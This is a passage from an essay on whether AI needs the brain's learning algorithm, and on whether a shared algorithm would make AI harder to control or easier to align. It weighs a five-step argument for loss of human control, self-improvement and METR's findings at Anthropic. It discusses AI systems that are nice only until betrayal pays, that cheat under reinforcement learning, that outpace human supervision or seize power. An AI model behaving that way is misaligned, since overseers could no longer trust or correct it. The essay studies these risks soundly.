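The same kind of test can favour the brain's wiring. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) reports a network with the wiring of an adult male fly, in which training adjusts one number for each connection. The researchers compared it with copies in which every neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. The original network did better than the rewired copies on addition and a small language task. Only the partners differed, so which neurons connect to each other must matter. It is unclear why a fly's wiring should help with addition, and the researchers call the evidence on wiring mixed.

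An earlier study of the worm *C. elegans*, *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* (2022), found that the worm's wiring also beat random wiring, and that networks matching only its overall statistics kept some of the benefit. But networks with the worm's wiring were much worse at recognising images than ordinary, more densely connected ones.

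### Why scale has mattered more

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly built their ideas about how people think into their systems, which helped for a while, but that general methods using much more computing then overtook those systems.

Convolution, an idea from the visual cortex, builds in assumptions about images that a network can also learn from enough data. In 2020 Google researchers compared convolutional networks with a transformer that had almost none of these assumptions built in. The convolutional networks did better when trained on about 1.3 million images, but the transformer matched or beat them when trained on 300 million.

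This fits with the fact that children learn to talk after hearing relatively little language. Ideas from the brain may help most where data are scarce, as in robotics, and least in predicting text, because LLM developers have had plenty of it.

The neuroscientist Renato Duarte looked at how often papers in each field cite the other. In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), he writes that the machinery and operating principles behind AI's recent achievements draw surprisingly little on neuroscience. The connection is growing, but mostly through neuroscientists using AI tools and AI researchers using classical concepts from neuroscience. According to two replies in The Transmitter, the influence is greater. One reply's argument is that citations miss the ideas people carried from one field to the other, and the other's is that many design choices in today's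 AI parallel supposed properties of the brain. A parallel is weaker evidence of borrowing than a citation, though, because engineers may have reached the same solution on their own.

David Sussillo has seen both sides of the split between neuroscience and AI. He spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs while also holding a post at Stanford. In 2022 he was one of 27 co-authors, with LeCun, Hawkins and Marblestone, on a paper led by Zador and Richards. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022) called neuroscience an important driver of progress in AI and asked for investment in research that joins the two. His interview in The Transmitter, *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (October 2026), covered how the fields had diverged and where they might still meet.

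Hardware helps explain the divergence. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that digital computers allow a richer range of mathematical operations than biological networks do, and that AI advances at the speed of computer chips while neuroscience moves slowly. AI researchers can often improve a system by training a larger network, without waiting for neuroscientists to agree on what the cortex does.

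### What success or failure would tell us

The success of one of these projects would be evidence for a shared algorithm only if the part borrowed from the brain caused the success and the brain really uses it. Convolution does improve performance, at least when data are limited, but the brain uses only something partly like it. The borrowed part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model doesn't cause its success. Flourish could test its own project by running Cortex AI's program on ordinary chips and an LLM on Cortex AI's hardware. If the savings came from the hardware, the company would have learned something about how the brain implements its algorithm but little about the algorithm itself.

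Failure would be harder to interpret, because the theory of the brain might be wrong or the system might be too small. Artificial neural networks were a minor approach for decades before there was enough data and computing to show what they could do. Byrnes similarly notes that there are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that simulations of them are only toy models. In his view, the failures so far show that nobody has understood the algorithm, but not how well it would work.

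His own prediction is easier to test. If a machine learned as much as a child does from a child's experience, without imitating vast amounts of text, that would be strong evidence that its designers had found a learning algorithm at least as good as the brain's. Researchers would still have to compare how connections change in the machine and in the brain to know whether the algorithms were the same. If LLMs instead came to do everything people can, including building companies without help, at least two quite different ways of learning would lead to general intelligence. Human abilities in a machine would then be even weaker evidence that it works as people do.

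## From a copyable algorithm to loss of human control

People might find it hard to control a machine that learned as well as a child, or an LLM that could build a company without help. One common argument concludes that they would lose control of it altogether. It begins with the human brain and has five steps:

1. Human thinking is a procedure, and a brain runs it on about 20 watts.
2. People can find and build that procedure, or another one as good.
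3. Machines can run it faster than brains do and in more copies, and the copies can pool what they learn.
4. People cannot supervise such machines quickly enough to keep up.
5. The machines' aims may differ from ours.

The conclusion depends on every step, so small doubts add up. Someone who thinks each step is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole chain a probability of about 33 per cent, which is still very high for a disaster of this size.

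### Thinking as a physical process

The brain is probably a machine, as every other organ of the body seems to be, in the sense that its parts affect one another according to laws. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that no computer program could match human reasoning, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought doesn't work by following rules. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, replies to these objections that the argument doesn't need a computer of the usual kind. Penrose, for instance, thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but engineers might be able to build devices that use the same processes.

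John Searle and Ned Block objected that even a perfect emulation of a brain might lack a mind. They may be right, but a system that merely behaved as if it were highly intelligent would have the same effects on the world, so their objection makes no difference to control. The remaining objection is that something non-physical steers the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness.

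The brain's power use of 20 watts matters more for the later steps, because it proves that general intelligence can run on that little power. A megawatt would be enough for 50,000 brains. But a digital chip might need far more power than living tissue to do the same work.

### Finding the procedure, or one as good

Chalmers gives two reasons to think that people can build human-level AI. The first is that people could emulate a brain. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, ought to manage it much faster.

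Evolution produced intelligence, but that is weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce. Any creature that asks how hard it is must live on a planet where intelligence arose, whether that happens on one suitable planet in ten or one in a trillion. Chalmers accepts that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. But engineers can study brains, so they don't have to start from nothing.

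A more accurate brain emulation reproduces the same mind more exactly, but it doesn't produce a more intelligent one. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. He thinks learning algorithms are extendible and emulation alone is not, though emulated brains on fast hardware could help researchers find an extendible method.

The second step includes "or another one as good", so it doesn't require AI to think as people do. *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 but found its moves in a very different way.

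A shared algorithm could still make general intelligence cheap to build, if engineers found the brain's learning algorithm and it explained why a child needs so much less data than an LLM. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AGI would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training, and a thousandth of the computing that went into the LLMs of 2022. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish that in 23 days.

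Byrnes doesn't defend the guess in that essay, and the guess depends heavily on his theory of the brain. But if he is right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence, and governments that watched only the largest data centres would learn little about these groups. If general intelligence instead needs something like today's LLMs, only a few companies can afford to build it, and their data centres are hard to hide.

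### More copies and faster thinking

A digital machine could outperform a brain that used exactly the same algorithm, because the machine can run on faster chips and its copies can pool what they learn. LLMs show that a machine can have both advantages without sharing the brain's algorithm.

Having more copies is not the same as thinking faster. If each step of a task depends on the one before, a hundred copies finish it no sooner than one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, makes a similar point about people in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She observes that a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done in an hour as one person, whereas someone who did everything ten times faster would.

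Copies are most useful when a problem allows many separate attempts and only one has to succeed. Live Science reported that OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came from about 10,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) working for 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 years of work at 2,000 hours a year.

The comparison overstates what the agents did, since many of them probably repeated one another's work or followed ideas that led nowhere. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, but OpenAI denies this. If Buckmaster is right, the agents were carrying out a human idea, though very quickly. Even so, no group of people could have done that amount of work in under four days.

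### The slowest part of the job

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined what would happen if human-level AIs took over the design of computer chips. If chip speed doubles with every two years of design work, the AIs would take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on. These periods add up to four years, at which point the speed would be infinite.

Physics rules that out, as Chalmers notes, and so do ordinary delays. Suppose each new chip also takes a year to manufacture, however fast its designers think. The first four cycles then last 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, and no cycle is shorter than a year. After three cycles, or 6.5 years, the AIs are eight times as fast as when they started.

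Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes bottlenecks of this kind one of five reasons to doubt that AI will improve itself explosively. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole process can go at most ten times faster. For a project that takes 100 days, of which 90 can speed up:

| Speed-up of the 90 days | Days the project takes | Overall speed-up |
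|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5.3 times |
| 100 times | 0.9 + 10 = 10.9 | 9.2 times |
| Unlimited | 0 + 10 = 10 | 10 times |

The overall speed-up is 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the share of the work that can be sped up and s is how many times faster that share gets done. Making the whole task 100 times faster requires speeding up at least 99 per cent of the work. Thorstad thinks some of the work will be hard to speed up, because AI that improves itself will need new mines, factories and power stations.

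This is a good argument against infinite speed, but it is much less reassuring about control. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one. The slow tenth of the work may also shrink as people reorganise around the fast part.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, argues that if a line of code is as valuable as it used to be, coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain could be well below eightfold because coding is only part of the job.

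If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code still needs as much other work as before, researchers could produce at most twice as much code even if coding took no time. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the other work limits output less strictly than this assumes or that much of the new code is less valuable. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

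### Whether improvements compound

Speed and copies alone would give us a great deal of human-level thinking. The argument is more alarming if machines also become better at thinking. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

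This relies on an assumption Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the hundredth is nearly 14,000 times as intelligent as the original. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, no generation is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the original. If each gain is 95 per cent of the one before, intelligence levels off at about seven times the original. A small departure from proportionality therefore changes the outcome enormously, and nobody knows how to measure that departure in advance.

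Thorstad expects the gains to shrink because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as much research as in 1971.

Yet the doublings continued, because companies put in the extra research, and copying makes it easy to add researchers. Progress speeds up if research grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and slows down if it grows more slowly. Suppose that each time an AI's efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it as researchers. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first takes a year, the second takes 1.5/2 = 0.75 years and the third 0.56. Progress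 speeds up until it reaches some physical limit. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, they take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 years, and progress slows down. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so Thorstad's evidence is consistent with both.

Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's own evidence is more convincing. Chalmers observed that the difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of the field, when the easy ideas were still available, and that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent but much worse at designing computers. Trends can also end. A well-known model from 1960 predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but forecasters now expect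 it to level off at around 11 billion.

Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear growth in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. However, those ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points has ten times better odds against the same opponent. Whether growth looks explosive depends partly on the scale, and Chalmers admits that his argument fails on some scales. He therefore suggests asking about particular abilities, such as programming. An AI that is better at programming may help build an even better programmer, but it may not also get better at running a company or deceiving people.

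### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its investigators saw internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, according to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, who quotes the report at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

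The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The investigators are confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

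Cotra, who did not work on the investigation, explains why AI must be making the researchers much more than twice as fast. A model's ability depends on how much computing power goes into its training and how well the training methods use it. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 while computing power still contributes 1, better methods have to contribute 3. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that methods are improving two to three times as fast as before.

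Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need chips. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work if the number of chips stays the same. To go two to three times as fast, researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Cotra suggests that the figure today may be closer to ten, because researchers have already used up some of the easier ideas. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. That is close to Cotra's figure, but it comes partly from informal polls, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

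The square root is a milder limit than the fixed tenth in the 100-day project. A fixed tenth caps the gain at ten times, while under the square root the gain keeps growing, though each further increase requires a larger speedup in the researchers' work. Nobody has established which limit better describes AI research. The investigators saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but they were not confident, because their view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as they received more data.

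Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would risk giving others a road map for going faster.

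Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That is a big assumption. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example applies here too, since one year of acceleration is weak evidence of how long it will last. The speed-up has also come mainly from AI helping people, not from AI doing research alone. But the finding does show that self-improvement can happen without advances in neuroscience, because the models speeding up Anthropic's research are LLMs, and they do so whether or not they think as people do.

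### A sudden jump or a steady climb

Byrnes expects a sudden jump for a different reason. He thinks the hard part is getting a brain-like AGI to do anything impressive. After that, he estimates, reaching superintelligence would take 0 to 30 person-years of research and at most about two calendar years. A single training run might cover the whole gap. Byrnes says AI 2027, a well-known scenario about LLMs, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap. He doesn't think LLMs will reach superintelligence or that a jump requires AI to improve itself.

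His reasoning depends on how such a system would learn. An LLM reaches roughly human level quickly by imitating people, but further progress is harder. A brain-like AGI would have to learn from scratch, and Byrnes sees no reason for it to stop at human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, needed little extra work to go from skilled to far better than any person. Byrnes also challenges those who expect gradual progress to name the obstacle that would hold a human-level system back for years, when it would be easy to add neurons, speed and copies.

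According to a long reply beneath the essay, the first working version of a brain-like algorithm would probably be very inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning, and researchers would need time to improve it. They would also combine it with LLMs and imitation, which would make it useful earlier and the transition smoother. A company with a large data centre would therefore have a powerful system more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. The reply also questions the example of Go. One version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, went from about the level of the thousandth-best player to slightly better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of its training. But the reply estimates that going from a skilled player to far beyond the best would take 30 to 300 times as much computing, and AI took many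 years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go.

The reply is probably right that a worse version will come first, as with almost every technology, but this may not give people much warning. A version 1,000 times less efficient than Byrnes expects would need about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, no more than GPT-4 did in 2022. Existing LLM data centres could run it immediately, so the inefficient stage might be short.

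A shared algorithm matters most in this dispute. If AI continues to develop from LLMs, people can watch its abilities grow from one release to the next, even if progress doubles in speed. If the brain runs a simple, undiscovered algorithm, a small group could go from an obscure demonstration to something far more capable than any LLM. Byrnes estimates that such an algorithm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away but stresses that nobody knows.

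### Whether people can keep up

Suppose 10,000 agents each write 1,000 words of reasoning an hour, day and night. That is 240 million words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000, so 2,000 people would be needed to read it all, and they would also have to understand it.

One objection is that supervisors rarely need to see everything. Passengers rely on autopilots that react faster than any pilot, and managers oversee thousands of employees whose work they could not do. The Navier–Stokes proof is an even better example, since a computer could check it without anyone following the agents' search.

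That works when there is a clear test of success. Business strategies, safety research and advice about a war are much harder to check, because mistakes may not show for years. METR's finding also concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to check. If AI improves faster on these tasks than on others, people may come to rely on it in areas where they can't tell how good it is. They can use other AIs to help check, but then they need some reason to trust those as well.

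METR's investigation is an example of the problem. Two of the unreleased models it describes finished training between August and October, during the investigation. In a separate assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By the time METR published this on 5 November, the July models were no longer the newest. Five days later, Anthropic announced that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress.

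People can also slow AI development. Chalmers expects superintelligence only if there are no "defeaters", in which he includes people deciding against it or actively preventing it. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Whether oversight falls behind therefore depends partly on politics, as well as on how fast machines can think.

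A cheap brain-like AGI would leave fewer options. A slowdown agreed between a few large companies wouldn't bind thousands of small groups, and Byrnes thinks even a careful developer with a secret lead could gain months at best. Such a system would also keep learning after its release. It might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it later, so passing a safety test would be less reassuring than it is for a model whose weights stay fixed.

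### Aims that differ from ours

The last step is only that a machine's aims may differ from ours, which hardly anyone denies. One reason for optimism is that a more intelligent system might also reason better about morality. Thorstad mentions this as a possible difficulty for the argument but adds that the system would need suitable moral motivation. A system could work out exactly what people value without caring about it. This step doesn't depend on whether the system thinks as people do, since people share the same kind of brain and still often have conflicting aims.

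A better objection is that different aims are dangerous only in a system powerful enough to act on them against everyone else. People already live with companies and governments whose aims differ from theirs, partly because rivals keep these in check, and many AIs might keep one another in check too. Byrnes replies that the first superintelligence could outbid or overpower all weaker AIs. He thinks this would happen even if AI advanced in five stages instead of one, because at least one stage would be a big enough leap.

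This reply depends on progress being sudden. If AI improves steadily and several companies stay close together, one system might never get far ahead of the rest. Even then, rival AIs would not necessarily protect people, because they could keep one another in check while all pursuing aims that nobody intended.

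## Whether a shared algorithm would make AI easier to align

If rival AIs would not protect people, much depends on value alignment, which means getting an AI to have the aims its makers or humanity intend. Jacob Cannell and the AI researcher Quintin Pope both defend versions of the idea that this would be easier with a machine that learned as people do, because people have long experience of one another. Byrnes also expects future AI to learn much as the brain does, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

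### Growing up among people

Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, predicts that artificial general intelligence will be "familiar and anthropomorphic". He thinks a learning system's objective, design and data determine what it becomes, and that highly intelligent systems all end up with much the same objective and design. The remaining factor is data, which he expects to be human because the AI will learn human languages and absorb human culture.

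An AI that grew up this way would have to learn what people want in order to predict them. Cannell therefore thinks that it would learn human values without extra effort, and that the hard part is getting it to act on them. In simplified form, his solution replaces the AI's own utility (a score for how much it wants an outcome) with an average of the utilities it predicts for others. Suppose plan A has a utility of 10 for the AI, 2 for Ana and −6 for Ben, while plan B has utilities of 1, 5 and 4. An AI that maximises its own utility picks A. Averaging Ana's and Ben's utilities gives −2 for A and 4.5 for B, so the altruistic AI picks B.

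Those predicted scores are hard to find because the network could have stored them anywhere among billions of connections. Cannell thinks evolution solved similar problems with crude inborn detectors. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes gives the example of a "face detector" in the human brainstem, which some evidence suggests actually responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. The cortex later learns a much better representation of faces. Because the detector and this representation are often active together, the brain can link its inborn reactions to the learned version. Cannell would use the same method for the welfare of others, or else find the relevant circuits in one trained AI and build them into the next.

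Cannell's AIs would start out selfish, because seeking power and options helps them learn, and would have to become altruistic as they matured. He proposes raising them in simulated worlds without computers, so that they could not suspect they were being tested. At the end, the most powerful one would choose between permanent power and giving up its life to revive the others. Even on his view, an AI learns only what people value from human data, and engineers would still have to make it care about those values.

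Pope is more optimistic about the methods developers already use. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that very few learning processes can produce powerful minds. Brains and leading AI systems both combine a lot of prediction with a little reinforcement learning, and training on human text makes them even more alike. He put the risk of doom at about 5 per cent.

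Pope also rejects Yudkowsky's analogy between AI training and evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Evolution could change only the genome, which Pope compares to an AI's training code, so it influenced people's values indirectly, whereas training changes an AI's weights directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to care about, while an AI trained on human text does have concepts of human values. This is a good objection to the analogy, but it only removes one reason for pessimism and does not show that training gives an AI the intended aims. Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but admits that this is hard, partly because developers often don't know exactly what their reward systems favour.

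### The same learning rule with different rewards

Byrnes accepts much of Cannell's premise about the learning algorithm, but he thinks one brain-like algorithm with 1,000 different reward functions could produce 1,000 wildly different sets of desires.

Two learners with the same learning rule and the same experiences can come to want different things if their rewards differ. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, each experience changes a learner's value V to V + α(r − V), where r is the reward and α is the learning rate. Suppose both learners start with a value of 0 for helping a stranger, and α is 0.5. Each helps three times and sees the stranger smile. One has an inborn drive that makes the smile worth a reward of 1, so its value for helping rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. The other gets no reward from smiles, so its value stays at 0. Both can predict the smile, but only the first wants to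 help.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines watching a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and will join the queue only if they already want some. Most people also want to fit in, or feel pity if Ahmed looks sad. Byrnes attributes these reactions to rewards from the steering subsystem. In *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he guesses that the part of this subsystem concerned with compassion would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, which nobody knows how to write. He expects a brain-like AGI without that part to treat people as one more mechanism to exploit.

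Cannell agrees that altruism probably needs some inborn social instincts, but he expects them to be simpler. For example, he thinks children learn to seek status because influencing their parents is useful, whereas Byrnes thinks the drive is innate. If Cannell is right, engineers have less to copy from the brain, but they probably still have to copy some social instincts.

People who lack empathy offer some evidence about how far someone can understand others without caring about them. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks to 318 adults to study narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The deficit that best connected the three traits was "affective dissonance", such as feeling pleasure at another person's pain, which the questionnaire measured separately from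 the ability to recognise what others feel.

This fits Byrnes's distinction, since a person can read others well and still not mind hurting them. But the study relied partly on self-reports, and it can't show whether the participants were born with different drives or acquired them. It also did not test whether they learn by the same rule as everyone else, though nothing suggests that they don't.

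More encouragingly, most people grow up reasonably considerate. Pope and Nora Belrose, in the essay Byrnes was answering, credit the role models, rewards and punishments that parents and societies provide. They argue that developers should do even better with an AI, because they can adjust its weights directly. Byrnes replies that evolution deserves most of the credit, as it does for people's four-chambered hearts, because children are born wanting to fit in. *Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that the human brain is predisposed to both cruelty and kindness, and that an AI sent to kindergarten would not respond as a child does.

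AIs could probably differ from one another more than people do, because nearly all people have broadly similar drives. A developer could give a brain-like AI any reward, including one for making paperclips.

### Whether shared concepts bring shared motives

Current LLMs are trained on a great deal of text about kindness and honesty. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, argues that this matters because a concept that a model acquires early in training is more likely to shape its motives. He accepts that a system can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But he also points out that fairly basic training has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations.

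*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical reply to Pope and Belrose, interprets the same behaviour differently. An AI may easily predict what people want but pursue a different goal that merely matches it during training. As conditions changed and the AI became more capable, that goal would stop matching what people want. Good behaviour so far is evidence against this, but it is weaker evidence about much more capable systems.

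Byrnes agrees that today's LLMs seem basically nice. He argues that they pick up human-like desires and habits by imitating human behaviour. Contrary to the usual argument, he therefore thinks LLMs are safer partly because their learning algorithm is *unlike* the brain's.

Byrnes also thinks this protection may weaken. In an invented example, 60 per cent of a model's behaviour after pre-training is nice and stays nice, 5 per cent is nice only until there is something to gain from betrayal, and 35 per cent is incoherent or unpleasant. Training on human ratings removes most of the last group but doesn't distinguish between the first two, so the ratio of lasting to false niceness stays at 12 to 1. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then lowers that ratio, because it rewards success even when the model lies or cheats. Byrnes's own diagram is only schematic and doesn't give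 these percentages. Developers can fix tasks that reward cheating, though he doubts they can remove the effect entirely.

In their second study, Lulla and colleagues trained leading LLMs on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires, and the models shifted towards antisocial answers on other tests too, in patterns close to those of the human participants. This supports Pope in one respect, because the traits fit together in the models roughly as they do in people. But the training hardly changed what the models knew, which shows that human-like concepts don't determine a model's motives. The models may have learned to play a type of person they had read about, and answers to questionnaires can't show whether they had acquired anything like a drive.

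### What may lie beneath human-sounding text

In *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, the blogger Max H (2023) argues that the human-like behaviour of LLMs reveals little about how they think. Max H asks whether an LLM trained on an alien civilisation's internet would think like the aliens or like our own LLMs, since it would produce alien-sounding text either way. Similarly, a model trained only on the output of computer programs might predict that output by interpolating from similar examples, without running anything like the programs.

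One commenter replied that LLMs do resemble people making snap judgements, and compared GPT-4 at chess to a slightly drunk grandmaster in a very fast game, with superb intuition but trouble calculating several moves ahead. Another commenter cited dozens of studies that match LLMs to brain activity. Max H answered that these studies concern the parts of the brain that process language, not human thought as a whole, and that different methods can produce similar mistakes. The evidence from arithmetic supports Max H, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which seems to add by different steps from the ones it describes.

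An AI could follow different steps from a human and still have the same aims, though, and Carlsmith questions how human-like those aims need to be. An image classifier can be reliable enough to use even if changes too small for a person to notice can fool it. Similarly, he thinks an AI with rather strange motives could be safe if it follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Its motives would have to be almost exactly right only if people gave it enormous power to pursue its own long-term goals.

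This weakens the claim that alien minds must lead to disaster, but Carlsmith concedes that strange motives are harder to predict in new situations. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives.

### Reading people and reading machines

A person's kind act is normally good evidence of kind intentions, because most people have social drives. Byrnes thinks the same inference works fairly well for an LLM that learned by imitating people. It would fail for a brain-like AI without those drives, which might act kindly only while doing so served its goals. So a shared learning algorithm would not be enough to let people judge a machine's intentions as they judge each other's.

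Researchers can also look inside a network, which Pope and Belrose emphasise is much easier than looking inside a brain. Byrnes agrees, but adds that it could still take decades to explain intuitively why an LLM wrote "apple" and not "banana". This access comes from running on digital chips, so a brain-like AI on the same chips would offer it too, but being more like the brain would not make its weights easier to read.

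Brain-like learning could even make testing harder, because the AI would keep changing after its tests. Developers could test a saved copy, but the version in use would become less like it over time. Byrnes also notes that a person can go on learning for years without losing a secret desire.

Cannell suggests listening to a brain-like AI's inner monologue. Byrnes thinks this is worth trying but expects gaps, because his own inner speech is full of invented terms and uses the same words for quite different thoughts.

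### Making models more brain-like for safety

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) assesses eight ways neuroscience might help make AI safer, including training AI on brain data, inferring the brain's reward functions, and using neuroscientists' methods to interpret neural networks. It recommends copying selected human properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, rather than the whole mind, because people wage war and have systematic biases, and even copying an admirable person would raise difficult questions. Inferring the reward functions comes closest to what Byrnes thinks is missing, but it is also one of the more conceptual proposals.

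Most experiments so far have tested perception. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 118 vision models on 106 measures of task performance and similarity to human or animal vision, and tested how well the models resisted images altered to fool them. Average similarity to biological vision was only weakly related to resistance, but some individual measures predicted it well, especially measures of whether a model responds to texture or shape.

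Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3*, tested whether models that process images more like the brain are better at resisting pressure from a user. They measured how well 12 vision-language models predicted fMRI recordings from eight people, then gave each model 6,400 exchanges in which a user tried to talk it out of a correct answer. Overall brain predictivity had no significant correlation with giving in (r = −0.255). For the early visual cortex alone, the correlation was −0.441, meaning that models that predicted its activity better tended to give in less. The researchers call this correlation reliable because their estimated range, −0.740 to −0.031, excludes zero.

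That is weak evidence, because the range barely excludes zero and an ordinary significance test on 12 models would give a p-value of about 0.15. The strongest result, from cases where users denied that something in the picture existed, had a p-value of 0.04. But it was the only significant result among 30 pairings of brain region and type of pressure, and one or two would be expected by chance.

Researchers have also tried to influence language models' moral reasoning and honesty. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model on moral judgements, on brain scans of people making such judgements, or on both. The models did not become significantly better at predicting brain activity, so the experiment could not show whether becoming more brain-like improves moral behaviour.

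*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) borrows the idea from empathy research that people represent their own states and other people's in overlapping ways. The researchers gave a model pairs of prompts, one about itself and one about someone else, and trained it to reduce the mean squared difference between the internal states the two prompts produced. After this training, they tested three language models on a text scenario that gave them a reason to deceive. In the smallest model, the share of deceptive answers fell from 73.6 to 17.2 per cent.

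This comes closer to changing a motive than the vision experiments do, but the model may have become honest in the scenario without caring about anyone. Too much overlap would also make it harder to predict someone with different beliefs, because that requires keeping their view separate from one's own. Merlin and Toneva's brain-misaligned models were worse at language tasks, which is a difference in ability, not aims.

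### Findings that would favour each side

The most direct experiment would keep the learning algorithm fixed and vary the rewards. Researchers could raise many brain-like agents in a simulated society, as Cannell proposes, and then give each one a chance to gain by harming others unseen. If agents with very different rewards mostly refrained, even as they became more capable, that would support Pope's view that powerful minds fall within a narrow range. If only the agents with social rewards refrained, that would support Byrnes's view that the learning algorithm doesn't determine an agent's aims. The agents must be able to gain from harm because Byrnes expects agents with quite different aims to behave alike when cooperation benefits them.

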